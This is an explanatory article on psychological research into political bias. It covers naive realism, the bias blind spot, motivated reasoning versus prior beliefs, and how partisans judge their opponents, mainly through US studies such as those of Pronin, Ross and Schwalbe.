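# Epistemic humility about one's own political views: motivated reasoning, the bias blind spot, and whether knowing about bias helps

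## The question and the terms it needs

Epistemic humility about one's own political views means holding those views while taking seriously the chance that they are wrong. Psychologists have spent decades studying what gets in the way, above all the habit of treating one's own politics as plain fact and other people's as a product of ignorance or bias. Philosophers disagree about how far a person who knows of this habit should lower their confidence. Much of the research comes from the United States, so most of the examples involve Democrats and Republicans.

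Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use a news story about a crime committed by an immigrant to show how a political argument turns into an argument about the other person's mind. Suppose Ruth favours more immigration and Martin favours less. Ruth thinks the newspaper has picked one lurid case and left out the overall crime rates. She thinks Martin is uninformed and would see this if he looked at the figures. Martin thinks Ruth has seen plenty of figures and is explaining away the costs of a policy she likes, so he takes her to be insincere, or at least not honest with herself. Neither thinks their own opinion needs this kind of explanation.

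Ruth and Martin disagree partly about priorities, such as how many immigrants a country should admit. But they also disagree about a fact, whether immigrants commit more crime than other residents, and disagreements that people see as factual seem to hurt more. The University of Michigan's *The false and the furious* reports four studies of this with more than 2,000 American adults. In one, some participants recalled a time when another person held a different belief from theirs, and others recalled a time when the other person's belief was incorrect. Those who recalled an incorrect belief reported feeling far more disturbed, frustrated and upset. The memories also differed in subject (one concerned living together before marriage, another a friend who thought soda and fast food harmless), so the comparison is loose, but the result fits the way Ruth and Martin talk to each other.

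### Naive realism

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward gave this pattern its name in the mid-1990s. Naive realism is the conviction that one sees the world as it is, so that reasonable and informed people should agree. Their 1996 chapter, "Naive Realism in Everyday Life", breaks it into three tenets:

1. I see things as they are. My beliefs and preferences follow from the facts.
2. Other people will therefore agree with me, provided they are reasonable and have the same information.
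3. Anyone who has not come round is uninformed, irrational or biased.

The third tenet follows from the other two. As Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) explain in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, if the facts dictated my response, they cannot also account for your different one, so the difference must come from you. It may come from a trait, such as selfishness. In political disputes, people more often blame a distorting influence, such as self-interest, pressure from friends or the media, and one is always available.

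Psychologists described the idea before it had a name. Gustav Ichheiser, a social psychologist, wrote in 1949 that people who are puzzled by someone else's views explain them by assigning that person "some basic intellectual and moral defect". Solomon Asch, best known for his experiments on conformity, argued around the same time that people who seem to judge the same thing differently may be judging different things, because each understands it differently.

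One could object that the first tenet is trivial, because to believe something is to think it true. Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross (2020) concede in *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election* that the conviction is "somewhat tautological". In an interview with the podcast You Are Not So Smart, Ross described a classroom trick based on this. He asked students for a favourite colour and a star sign before "divining" their politics: you are as liberal as it is reasonable to be, people to your left are naive, and people to your right lack compassion. The trick worked because anyone who thought a more liberal position more reasonable would already have moved there. Ross also liked to quote the comedian George Carlin's joke that every slower driver is an idiot and every faster one a maniac, according to Nautilus' *Are You a Naïve Realist?* (2022).

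Naive realism goes beyond the tautology in how it explains other people. Martin can believe that he is right about immigration and also believe that Ruth reached her view by thinking honestly and competently from different experiences. Naive realism rules out that second belief. Ross added that people know their upbringing and experience shaped them, but they count their own experiences as a source of insight and other people's as a source of bias. He also said that in forty years of arranging dialogue between groups in conflict, in Northern Ireland and the Middle East, nobody had ever told him they wanted to meet the other side to have their own errors corrected. This is one man's recollection, but it is striking because he was talking about people who were willing to take part.

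### Three ways to misjudge one's own objectivity

Three narrower terms pick out particular mistakes, and they are easy to run together.

The *objectivity illusion* is the belief that one's own side bases its views on facts and reasons while the other side's views come from bias. Ruth shows it if she thinks that supporters of immigration have generally read the evidence and that opponents have generally been swayed by cable news.

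The *bias blind spot* means rating oneself as less prone to bias than other people, including people on one's own side. It is named after the spot on the retina, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, that cannot detect light. A party member who thinks both parties are hopelessly tribal but sees himself as the exception has the blind spot without the objectivity illusion.

One proposed reason for the blind spot is the *introspection illusion*, the tendency to trust introspection to show whether one is biased, though it cannot detect most bias. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross give the example of a manager who wonders whether a colleague's warmth is biasing her judgement of the colleague's plan for the sales team. She looks inward, finds sensible reasons for liking the plan, and feels reassured. The reasons may be good, but she would probably have found some whether or not the warmth had influenced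 her, so finding them tells her little. Yet when other people report that they looked inward and found no bias, she trusts their reports much less than her own.

To determine whether a given person is biased, researchers need, in addition to these terms, a measure of bias that does not depend on anyone's opinion of themselves.

### Partisan bias, and one explanation of it

The usual measure compares reactions to the same information under different political descriptions. In an experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, Democrats and Republicans read identical welfare policies. Some participants learned that most Democrats in Congress backed the policy, and others learned that most Republicans did. Members of both parties liked the policy better when their own side supported it. Information that a party supports or opposes a policy is called a *party cue*.

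Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, define partisan bias as the general tendency to evaluate otherwise identical information more favourably when it suits one's political beliefs or allegiances. This definition leaves open why people do this, the question on which the literature is most divided.

Motivated reasoning, one candidate cause, is reasoning bent by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. The standard account, social psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes an accuracy motive, the wish to be right whatever the answer turns out to be, from a directional motive, the wish for one preferred answer. Both influence which memories, rules and methods a person brings to a problem. People with an accuracy motive use the methods they think most appropriate, while people with a directional motive use the ones most likely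 to produce the answer they want.

Accuracy motives change how people think. Kunda reviewed experiments in which participants who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on ethnic stereotypes when grading essays, and less on the information they received first. If they learned this only after reading the material, it made no difference. Wanting to be right helps only people who have a better method available and recognise it as better. In one experiment, participants who tried harder gave more weight to irrelevant details.

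Kunda's most important point about directional motives is that they have limits. People try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate onlooker, and they adopt the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits". A student who wants to believe she will do well at university recalls her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and perhaps works out a theory of why her personality suits academic work. Each step is reasonable, but she does not notice that she searched only part of her memory and could have built the opposite case if she had wanted to. Kunda describes such people as maintaining an "illusion of objectivity" about their own reasoning, which is related to the objectivity illusion defined above, though that one involves a comparison between two sides. When the contrary evidence is strong enough, people can no longer make the case they want and accept the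 unwelcome answer.

If Kunda is right, a well-argued political opinion doesn't prove that its holder reasoned without a directional motive, because such a motive leads people to construct arguments. The holder would also be sincere, so Martin would be wrong to suspect that Ruth privately knows better, even if her wishes had shaped everything she believes about crime.

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, note that some writers call all reasoning motivated, since the wish to be right is also a motive, but that most keep the term for cases where a directional motive, the wish to reach a particular conclusion, dominates. The narrower meaning is the one that matters for politics. Hutmacher and colleagues also favour treating the two motives as separate quantities, so that a person can both care a great deal about the truth and badly want one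 answer. This seems to describe most people who argue about politics.

### Why a prior belief can look like a wish

The rival explanation of partisan bias needs no wishes at all. A *prior belief* is how likely a person thought a claim was before seeing the new evidence. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, split it into a best guess and the person's confidence in that guess. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising beliefs, gives the prior a legitimate role:

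odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose Ruth thinks it 80% likely that immigrants commit less crime than other residents, and Martin thinks it 20% likely. In odds, that is 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. Both then read a study that is three times as probable if the claim is true, so each multiplies their odds by 3. Ruth's odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%, and Martin's rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. They still disagree, although they gave the study the same weight and neither made a mistake in handling it.

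Suppose Martin trusts the researchers less because he thinks academics lean towards Ruth's side. He might treat the study as only 1.2 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and he would end at about 23%. To an observer, he looks just like a man dismissing evidence he dislikes, and perhaps he is. But a person who wants only the truth and has come to distrust a source would do the same. Druckman and McGrath argue that most of the evidence on climate opinion fits both explanations equally well.

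The same ambiguity affects the party-cue experiment, because party labels carry information. According to an article from the University at Buffalo, most voters lack the time to study every policy, and a party's support is a useful shortcut. A Democrat who believes that her party usually writes better welfare laws has some reason to think better of a law with the party's name on it. So the label changes both what she wants to conclude and what she has grounds to expect. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this confound often undermines the inference from partisan bias to motivated reasoning, both in party-cue studies and in studies that vary only the results of a piece of research.

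*Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019), by researchers who had pooled the experiments on partisan bias, gives a serious reply from the opposite camp. It accepts that a prior should affect what a person ends up believing, but denies that it should decide how good the new evidence is, since Bayes' theorem does not specify how to set the likelihood ratio. Someone who graded every study by its fit with what he already thought could never learn that he was wrong. That is surely right about the extreme case, but few people are that extreme, and it is still hard to say how much weight a surprising result should lose just for being surprising.

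Partisan bias is an observed pattern, and motivated reasoning is one explanation of it. That explanation is easiest to test when people hope for one thing and expect another. A football fan may hope for a win but expect a defeat, and his reaction to an injury report could show whether his hope or his expectation is influencing him. In politics, people mostly expect what they hope for, which makes the causes hard to separate. People casually say "You only believe that because you want to," but this is a claim about causes that experimenters have found hard to establish, even with thousands of participants.

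### How to read the numbers

This research often reports the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. Men are on average roughly 14 centimetres taller than women, and the standard deviation within each sex is about 7 centimetres, so d is about 2. That is enormous for psychology, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. At a d of 0.5, a randomly chosen member of the higher group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 64% of the time. At 0.2 the figure is 56%, close to the 50% expected if the groups did not differ.

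The correlation r runs from -1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities go together. Among adults, height and weight correlate at around 0.4 or 0.5, so taller people tend to be heavier, with plenty of exceptions. Schwalbe and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, 0.82, between the same voters' scores on the objectivity illusion measured 24 days apart. A correlation does not show which quantity causes the other, or whether something else causes both. Researchers sometimes report a difference between two groups as an r, and when the groups are the same size, an r of 0.25 equals a d of about 0.5.

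When the same people rate both their allies and their opponents, some researchers, including Schwalbe and colleagues, calculate d by dividing the average gap by the spread of the individual gaps instead of the spread of the ratings. The two methods can give substantially different values, so a d from this type of survey is not on quite the same scale as a d from an experiment on two separate groups.

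### Three questions

The first question is whether people misjudge their own side's objectivity. Rating one's own side as more objective is not in itself an error, because on a given issue it may well be. But when each side rates itself as more objective, at least one must be wrong. Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican, and members of each party gave the higher rating to the other. We can't tell from the ratings alone who is wrong, or by how much.

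If people do misjudge it, the cause could be directional motives, differing priors or misplaced trust in introspection, and these would call for different remedies. Better evidence from a source Martin trusts might move him if his problem is distrust, but if he wants his view to be true, Kunda's account suggests that he will find a flaw in that source too, at least until he runs out of plausible ones.

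The last question is whether knowing about these biases helps. The theory gives a reason for doubt, because a person who learns that political opinions are prone to bias, then looks inward and finds none, gains a new explanation for why other people disagree. *Intellectual humility*, the measured trait of recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong, also differs from epistemic humility towards a particular view. Ruth might score high on a questionnaire about the trait and never apply it to her views on immigration. Researchers have studied the three questions with rating surveys, experiments that show both sides identical evidence, designs that separate the influence of wishes from that of prior beliefs, comparisons of self-rated with measured bias, and trials that teach people about bias and then test for a change.

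## Surveys in which people compare their own bias with other people's

The simplest way to find out whether people exempt themselves from bias is to describe a bias and ask them how much they and others show it. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) did this first in *The Bias Blind Spot*, which gave the effect its name. They wrote short descriptions of eight biases documented in earlier experiments. Three of these matter in political arguments: judging new information by whether it fits existing beliefs, seeing media coverage as hostile to one's own side, and thinking less of a proposal because the other side in a negotiation made it. The other five were taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure, talking oneself into liking an option after choosing it, letting one good quality colour the impression of a whole person (the halo effect), blaming victims for their misfortune, and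 letting self-interest shape one's idea of the common good. The descriptions used the words "effect" and "tendency" but never "bias".

Twenty-four Stanford students rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how strongly they showed each of eight biases and how strongly the average American did. They gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75, and they rated themselves lower on all eight. Students at a selective university might reasonably think they reason better than most Americans, so the next year's class of 30 compared themselves with their average classmate instead. The gap was smaller, with 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for the classmate, and it was statistically significant for only four of the biases. Those four did not include fitting new information to old beliefs or seeing the media as hostile, the two that come up most in politics, but a class of 30 is too small to show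 much about any single bias.

The third group was 76 travellers waiting for flights at San Francisco airport, who filled in the survey in return for a lottery ticket. They rated themselves directly against the average traveller there that day, on a scale from "much less" to "much more" susceptible. They too claimed to be less biased than the other travellers.

The second class also rated three failings that people easily notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). The students did not rate themselves better than their classmates on these, and if anything rated themselves slightly worse. Pronin and colleagues took this as evidence against simple vanity, because people who want to look good should also claim to procrastinate less. They proposed instead that people are aware of their stage fright but don't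 notice the halo effect when it happens to them.

The airport survey was meant to test whether people claim to be less biased than others because biases are hard to notice in oneself or because of vanity, but it could not separate the two. Six psychology students rated each of 16 biases on how aware people eventually become of having it and how badly it reflects on them. The list now included some endearing errors, such as trusting strangers too much and thinking too highly of one's friends. Travellers rated themselves about half a point less prone than others to the biases that are hard to notice, and no less prone to the noticeable ones. But they also rated themselves less prone to the discreditable biases and no less prone to the harmless ones, and the discreditable biases were mostly the ones that are hard to notice. Across the 16 biases, the advantage people claimed correlated at 0.70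 with how discreditable a bias was and at 0.42 with how hard it was to notice. That leans towards vanity, though 16 biases are too few to put much weight on the difference between the correlations. Pronin and colleagues suggest that the two factors affect each other, because people who notice a fault in themselves come to see it as normal and forgivable, while people who think a fault disgraceful try to get rid of it, and so keep it only if they fail to see it.

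### Naming the bias to people who have just shown it

In a follow-up, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with other Stanford students on dependability, objectivity, consideration for others, snobbery, deceptiveness and selfishness. Seventy-nine rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how they thought the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Of the 79, 24% said they had been too generous to themselves, 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest.

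These answers show less bias than they seem to. If the 91 were typical Stanford students, about 45 were better than the median student and could fairly stand by that claim. That leaves about 34 who overrated themselves, but only 19 people admitted doing so. Some students therefore denied a bias they had just shown, though it's impossible to tell which ones.

The last experiment in the paper comes closer to showing that particular individuals misjudge their own bias. Twenty pairs of strangers took a bogus test of "social intelligence" and received scores that the experimenters had assigned at random, one partner at the 80th percentile and the other at the 30th. In 15 of the pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. The participants then read a description of this self-protective tendency, saw both sets of scores and ratings, and judged how much each person's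 score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. On a 7-point scale, their average rating was 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. Because the scores were random, neither partner had better grounds for trusting the test, which weakens the usual defence that "I really am less biased." The result comes almost entirely from the high scorers, though. They thought the scores had influenced their partner's criticism of the test (5.00) more than their own approval of it (3.67), whereas the low scorers thought both partners were influenced about equally. A second question, which only named the tendency, produced a smaller gap that could have been due to chance.

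### The replication

All these samples were small, and most of the participants were students at one university. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the surveys in three preregistered experiments (they published their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data). The 969 participants were 45 students in Hong Kong and two samples of 303 and 621 American online workers. The blind spot appeared in every sample, with an average d of -1.00, compared with -0.86 in the original study. The minus sign means that people rated themselves lower than they rated others. The Hong Kong students were taking a social psychology course and already knew something about biases in judgement, but they still rated themselves 5.60 and the average student at their university 6.35.

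Surprisingly, with larger samples, people also claimed fewer personal shortcomings than others, such as procrastinating, fearing public speaking and planning badly (d = -0.34). Chandrashekar and colleagues think the original study missed this gap because it had too few participants, which seems right. People therefore claim some advantage even on failings they can hardly overlook, which removes the clearest evidence against vanity as an explanation for the blind spot. But the gap was still clearly larger for biases than for shortcomings, so the general habit of rating oneself above average seems to explain only part of the blind spot.

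The refusal to admit bias also replicated. After reading about the better-than-average effect, only 21% of 43 students from the same Hong Kong class and 18% of the 621 Americans agreed that they had rated themselves too favourably. These percentages include people who had not rated themselves above average, so they make denial look slightly more common than it was.

### Predictions instead of ratings

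Asking people directly how biased they are invites them to defend themselves. In *Bias in bias recognition*, Wang and Jeon (2020) tried to avoid this by having people predict reactions to everyday situations. In their first study, 1,014 American online workers read 16 scenarios, and each person predicted either their own reactions or those of a named character. In one scenario, a professor evaluates a job candidate called Bill, whom she knows and likes, and who publishes about as much as the rest of the department. Half of the participants predicted how productive a professor named Nancy would judge Bill to be, and half predicted their own judgement. A favourable prediction meant that the participant expected fondness for Bill to influence the judgement.

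On a scale from -4 to +4, where positive numbers mean judgements bent towards prior attitudes, people predicted 0.26 for others and 0.02 for themselves, a difference of d = 0.43. This is much smaller than the gap from direct questioning, where the largest sample in the replication gives a d of about 1.5 when calculated the same way. Some of the difference may come from defensiveness under direct questioning, but the two kinds of task differ in too many ways to tell how much. People also expected little bias from anyone, predicting that others would be slightly swayed and that they themselves would not be swayed at all.

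A second study, with 1,004 new participants, used the same design to study prejudice. Asked to choose between two equally recommended neurologists, Tom and Emily, people thought others were more likely than they were to favour Tom. The gap appeared for sexism, ageism, racism and class prejudice, with d ranging from 0.20 for racism to 0.60 for class. The gap may be smallest for racism because people are reluctant to accuse even an imaginary stranger of it, but this is a guess.

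In both studies the gap was widest among people who agreed most strongly that bias is common, for example that "people see what they want to see". A stronger belief in human bias went along with more suspicion of other people but little more suspicion of oneself. Wang and Jeon caution that participants may have had other people in mind when they responded to those general statements, which would make the finding partly circular.

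The gap disappeared in the third study. Its 1,009 participants read scenarios about two people who start with opposite attitudes. Steve dislikes a colleague, Sarah, while Bob likes her, and Sarah gives $50 to a collection for someone whose house has burned down. One group predicted how generous Steve and Bob would each think the gift was. The other group imagined being Steve and predicted their own reaction and Bob's.

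| Who made the predictions | Bias expected in the person who dislikes Sarah | Bias expected in Bob |
|---|---|---|
| People judging Steve and Bob | 1.46 | 1.30 |
| People judging themselves and Bob | 1.11 | 1.14 |

*Average scores over eight scenarios; a higher score means that prior attitudes were expected to have more influence.*

People who judged themselves alongside Bob expected almost exactly as much bias in him as in themselves, because they expected less bias in him than the other group did. They still expected less bias in themselves than the other group expected in Steve, whose position was identical. Wang and Jeon conclude that the comparison made people more charitable to others without making them more alert to their own bias. That is probably right, but no group in this study predicted only its own reactions, so people's view of themselves may have shifted as well. Wang and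 Jeon also chose scenarios about soymilk, football boots and parties to keep ideology out, so the result may not carry over to politics. If it did, Martin would think Ruth less biased than he had supposed, but he would not think himself more biased.

### Four explanations

The blind spot shows up clearly in people's ratings, but researchers disagree about its cause. One explanation is the introspection illusion, in which people check themselves for bias by introspecting but check others by looking at their behaviour. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that introspection is persuasive partly because most people can remember accepting evidence they would rather have rejected, and these memories seem to prove that they are not the sort of person who distorts the facts. Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler reported in 2007 that participants said they relied more on introspection to judge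 themselves and more on general behaviour to judge others, which supports the introspection account.

The obvious alternative explanation is that people rate themselves as less biased than others because bias is a bad trait and they like to think well of themselves. The replication made this explanation more plausible, at least as a partial one.

A third possibility is that the people who claim to be less biased are correct. The fourth is that the blind spot is a result of how the surveys word the question. Participants read that psychologists have found that "people" show some tendency, and then rate how much the average person shows it. Cooperative participants accept the statement as true and repeat it in their rating. Because the statement isn't about them in particular, it doesn't constrain how they rate themselves.

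Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested the introspection, self-knowledge and conversational explanations in two experiments with 1,057 Canadians and Americans. In the first, 653 people each rated seven of 14 biases. The blind spot appeared for all 14 biases (d = 0.45 overall). Two of the descriptions were openly political. People thought themselves less likely than the average respondent to argue away bad news about a favourite candidate (4.16 against 4.80 on a 7-point scale), and less likely to judge candidates by their own interests (4.66 against 5.08).

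If the blind spot were accurate self-knowledge, people who claimed a bigger advantage over others would be less biased. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or on a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing evidence, did have slightly larger blind spots (correlations between 0.16 and 0.20), which gives this explanation some support. In the second experiment, 404 people also completed tasks that elicit six of the biases. For five of the six, the size of a person's blind spot had no detectable connection with how biased their answers were. The exception was the halo effect, where people with a larger blind spot showed less bias. Mandel and colleagues reject the self-knowledge explanation because of these results, but the test was fairly weak. Each person saw only one of two versions of each task, and the researchers estimated individual bias from how far the person's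 answer was from the average answer to the other version. With so little information per person, a modest amount of real self-knowledge could easily go undetected.

The introspection illusion was only a slightly better explanation. Participants reported how much they had tried to "get inside" their own or the average respondent's head, and how much they had considered how people generally behave. They relied more on general behaviour in both cases, and only somewhat less so when they judged themselves. People who leaned more on introspection for themselves than for others had larger blind spots, but the correlation was 0.11, or about 1% of the variation between people. These results count against introspection as the main cause. One could reply that the measure depends on people knowing how they reached a judgement, which the introspection illusion puts in doubt.

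Mandel and colleagues think the conversational explanation fits their results best. If participants were just repeating what they had read about people in general, most of them should have rated others above the midpoint of the scale. In the first experiment 74% did so, and in the second 78%, while 50% and 62% rated themselves above it. Ratings of others should also have varied less than ratings of oneself, because everyone had read the same statement, and they did. If this explanation is complete, the blind spot matters little outside the laboratory, and courses that try to cure it are a waste of effort.

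But both predictions would come true without any conversational effect. If everyone knew exactly how biased they were and how biased the average person was, their ratings of the average person would be identical, while their self-ratings would differ because people differ. So we should expect self-ratings to vary more on nearly any account. A large blind spot, whatever its cause, would also lead most people to rate others above the midpoint. The conversational explanation also doesn't easily account for the gap found with the scenarios about Nancy and Bill, which contain no claim that people are biased. It probably explains part of the large effect in direct surveys, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

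### Friends, allies and opponents

In the first Stanford survey, the students also rated one of their parents. They thought the parent less biased than the average American on every item, and about as biased as themselves. Mandel and colleagues count this in favour of the conversational explanation, since people can accept a statement about people in general without applying it to their own parent. The result is harder to explain by the introspection illusion, because students can't observe a parent's thoughts any more than a stranger's. But a simpler explanation may be that people excuse those they are fond of.

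Walker and colleagues (2026) tested this reading in *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased*. In their first experiment, people saw themselves as considerably less biased than both the average survey respondent and someone they knew personally and disliked, but not as less biased than someone they knew and liked. Knowing someone personally is therefore not enough to stop people from seeing them as more biased than themselves. The result is also a problem for the conversational account, because a general statement about people would apply equally to a disliked acquaintance and a friend.

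Two further experiments did the same with Democrats and Republicans. Members of both parties judged themselves somewhat less biased than people in their own party and much less biased than their opponents. The first gap is the bias blind spot alone, because people are comparing themselves with their own allies. The second, much larger gap also includes the objectivity illusion. A Republican who compares himself with the average American is comparing himself with both allies and opponents, so the gap in an ordinary blind-spot survey may depend a good deal on whom he has in mind.

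In all three experiments, liking mediated the effect, meaning that differences in how warmly people felt towards the person they were judging statistically accounted for at least some of the differences in how biased they thought that person was. The obvious interpretation is that disliking someone leads people to see them as biased, but the reverse is also possible. If Ruth has concluded that Martin explains away every figure she shows him, she has a reason to like him less. Mediation analysis alone can't show which came first, because the researchers chose whom people judged but did not assign how they felt.

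### What an average leaves open

Some people really are less biased than average, and a survey of this kind cannot pick them out. How much anyone can conclude from the gap depends first on the comparison group. Stanford students who think themselves less biased than the average American may all be correct. But a class whose members rate themselves at 5.05 and their average classmate at 5.85 has made a mistake somewhere, because the average of the class cannot be lower than itself. (This assumes that people use the scale in the same way for themselves and others, which is not certain.)

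People may see themselves as less biased than others because they underestimate their own bias or because they overestimate other people's. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* describes work by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning in which students predicted how many flowers they and their peers would buy for a campus charity. They expected self-interest to limit their peers' purchases but hardly affect their own. They were about right about their peers and wrong about themselves. The same review also describes studies by Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner in which people overestimated how much money would influence other people's willingness to give blood, and how far smokers and non-smokers would disagree about smoking restrictions.

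Suppose, though, that people misjudge only their own bias. A d of -1.00 of the kind in the replication means that about 84% of people rate themselves as less biased than others, if the gaps between the two ratings follow a bell curve. Only half of people can be less biased than the median person, so at least a third of all respondents are wrong. If Ruth tells a survey that she is less biased than most people, and her answer is unrelated to the truth, the chance that she is right is 50%. If everyone who truly is less biased than most says so, the chance rises to about 60%, the highest it can be on her word alone.

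## How partisans judge the minds and motives of their opponents

Few of the voters whom Schwalbe and colleagues surveyed during the 2016 US presidential election believed that their political opponents reasoned about as well as their allies. A person could believe this and still think herself less biased than her neighbours. The researchers recruited 870 online workers on the day of the first televised debate between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and questioned them before it began, the next day, and after the final debate, when 509 were still taking part.

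Participants in the first survey rated how much seven influences had affected the average American who supported each candidate, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Three are proper grounds for a political opinion: careful consideration, knowledge of facts and history, and concern for the country's best interests. The other four are biases: biased media coverage, misinformation, propaganda and self-interest. A camp's score is the average rating of the three proper influences minus the average rating of the four biases, so a score above zero means that participants rated the proper influences higher.

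Clinton supporters rated their own camp 5.12 for proper influences and 3.92 for biases, a net score of 1.20. They rated Trump supporters 2.65 and 5.74, a net score of -3.09. The size of the objectivity illusion is the distance between the two net scores, which was 4.29 points among Clinton supporters and 4.16 among Trump supporters.

Across both camps, the average gap was 1.38 times the standard deviation of individual gaps (d = 1.38). If those gaps follow a bell curve, about 92% of partisans placed their own camp ahead. The illusion grew with commitment, from a d of 0.99 among people who only leaned towards a candidate to 2.08 among very strong supporters. The gaps were nearly the same size in both camps, except that very strong Trump supporters showed a somewhat larger gap than very strong Clinton supporters (6.43 points against 5.57).

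Participants also rated the personal traits of each camp. Both sides considered themselves more patriotic and more compassionate than their opponents. Trump supporters thought their opponents especially lacking in patriotism, and Clinton supporters thought theirs especially lacking in compassion.

Three debates and 24 days of campaigning barely changed the illusion. The last survey repeated the questions on only two of the seven influences, knowledge of facts and misinformation, and the gap on those two shrank from 5.13 points to 4.79.

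### The view from the undecided voters

The 125 undecided voters thought that bias outweighed reasons in both camps, scoring Trump supporters at -1.93 and Clinton supporters at -1.52. Partisans gave their opponents -3.00 on average and their allies +1.24. They were therefore about 1.3 points harsher on their opponents than the undecided voters were, and about 3 points more generous to their allies. By this measure, the illusion consists mostly of overrating one's own side. But undecided voters aren't a neutral standard, because someone who likes neither candidate has a reason to think poorly of anyone who does.

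A second study, two days before the election, used a fairer comparison. About 1,700 new participants each read a fictitious blog post by "Robert Miles" explaining his support for either Trump or Clinton. Schwalbe and colleagues tried to make the two posts equal in quality and extremity, and undecided voters rated the two versions of Miles about equally (0.24 and -0.08). Partisans gave him 2.66 when he backed their candidate and -1.57 when he backed the other one. They could not justify this gap by saying that the other camp's voters really are worse informed, because they were judging one author whose arguments were of similar quality either way. They could still say that he had reached the wrong conclusion, and that people who reason well usually reach the right one.

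### What the illusion predicted, and why that is not proof of cause

Schwalbe and colleagues then asked whether the illusion at the start of the campaign predicted what people later thought and did. They compared people who scored one standard deviation above the average on the illusion with people who scored one standard deviation below it. By their estimates, 91% of high scorers thought their candidate had won the debates, against 64% of low scorers. When offered a book in a lottery, 16% of high scorers chose one that favoured the other candidate, against 40% of low scorers. An estimated 1% of high scorers switched sides or became undecided by the end, compared with 15% of low scorers. High scorers also expected to be more upset if a son or daughter married a committed supporter of the other party.

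Their support for their own candidate also hardened more over the 24 days. Schwalbe and colleagues consider this their most important result, but the correlation was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people.

Because the ratings came first, the later hardening can't have caused them, but both could have a common cause. A fierce partisan will probably rate opponents as biased in September, declare victory the morning after the debate and hold firmer views by October, even if the first doesn't cause the others. The researchers adjusted for how strongly people supported their candidate at the start, and most of the links remained. But the question allowed only three answers (leaning, strong and very strong), so two people who both chose "strong" could differ a good deal, and the illusion score may have captured that difference.

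It is also unclear what the score measures. People's ratings of a camp's influences correlated above 0.75 with their ratings of its traits, so both may partly reflect how much they liked the camp. Liking also explained part of the ratings of disliked acquaintances in the experiments by Walker and colleagues. After the researchers adjusted for the trait ratings, the illusion still predicted later behaviour in the first study, but some of its links to hostility disappeared in the second. Schwalbe and colleagues say that their data do not support causal claims. To support one, a study would have to change people's beliefs about their opponents' bias and see whether their behaviour changed too.

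### Ignorant or wicked?

Participants in the second study also rated how evil the other candidate's supporters were. Among Clinton supporters, 13% called the average Trump supporter very or extremely evil, and 18% of Trump supporters said the same of the average Clinton supporter. Similar percentages thought their opponents very or extremely likely to commit a deadly act of terrorism. These minorities are disturbing, but most partisans evidently explained their opponents' votes in some other way.

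The American columnist Charles Krauthammer proposed that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022), in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, tested this in four studies with 1,660 Americans. Participants rated both sides on 12 unflattering descriptions, six about intelligence, such as "illogical" and "don't appreciate facts", and six about morality, such as "have bad intentions" and "willing to harm others". In the second study, North Carolinians used the same list to explain why liberals and conservatives had voted as they did on six amendments to the state constitution.

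| Participants | Opponents: unintelligent | Opponents: immoral | Own side: unintelligent | Own side: immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.44 | 3.67 | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| North Carolinians, after a vote | 4.18 | 3.19 | 2.34 | 1.88 |
| Representative sample | 4.35 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Online workers, who also guessed how each side sees the other | 4.87 | 4.18 | 2.33 | 2.16 |

*Average ratings from 1 to 7. In the first two studies they express how many people the description fits, and in the last two how far the participant agrees with it.*

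In every study, both sides rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral, which contradicts Krauthammer. The gap was smallest in the representative sample, where the average immorality rating was almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average neither agreed nor disagreed that their opponents were immoral.

The gap could come partly from the wording. It is easier to agree that someone is "not thinking clearly" than that he has "bad moral character", and an average over a list depends on how harsh the items are. Hartman and colleagues reply that if wording contributed to the gap, people would not have rated their own side as more unintelligent than immoral too. This seems backwards to me, because milder items should attract more agreement whoever the target is, and in the first two studies they did.

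A better defence of the finding is that the gap was wider for opponents than for allies in all four studies. This is not decisive, because people rated their own side so near the bottom of the scale that there was little room for a gap.

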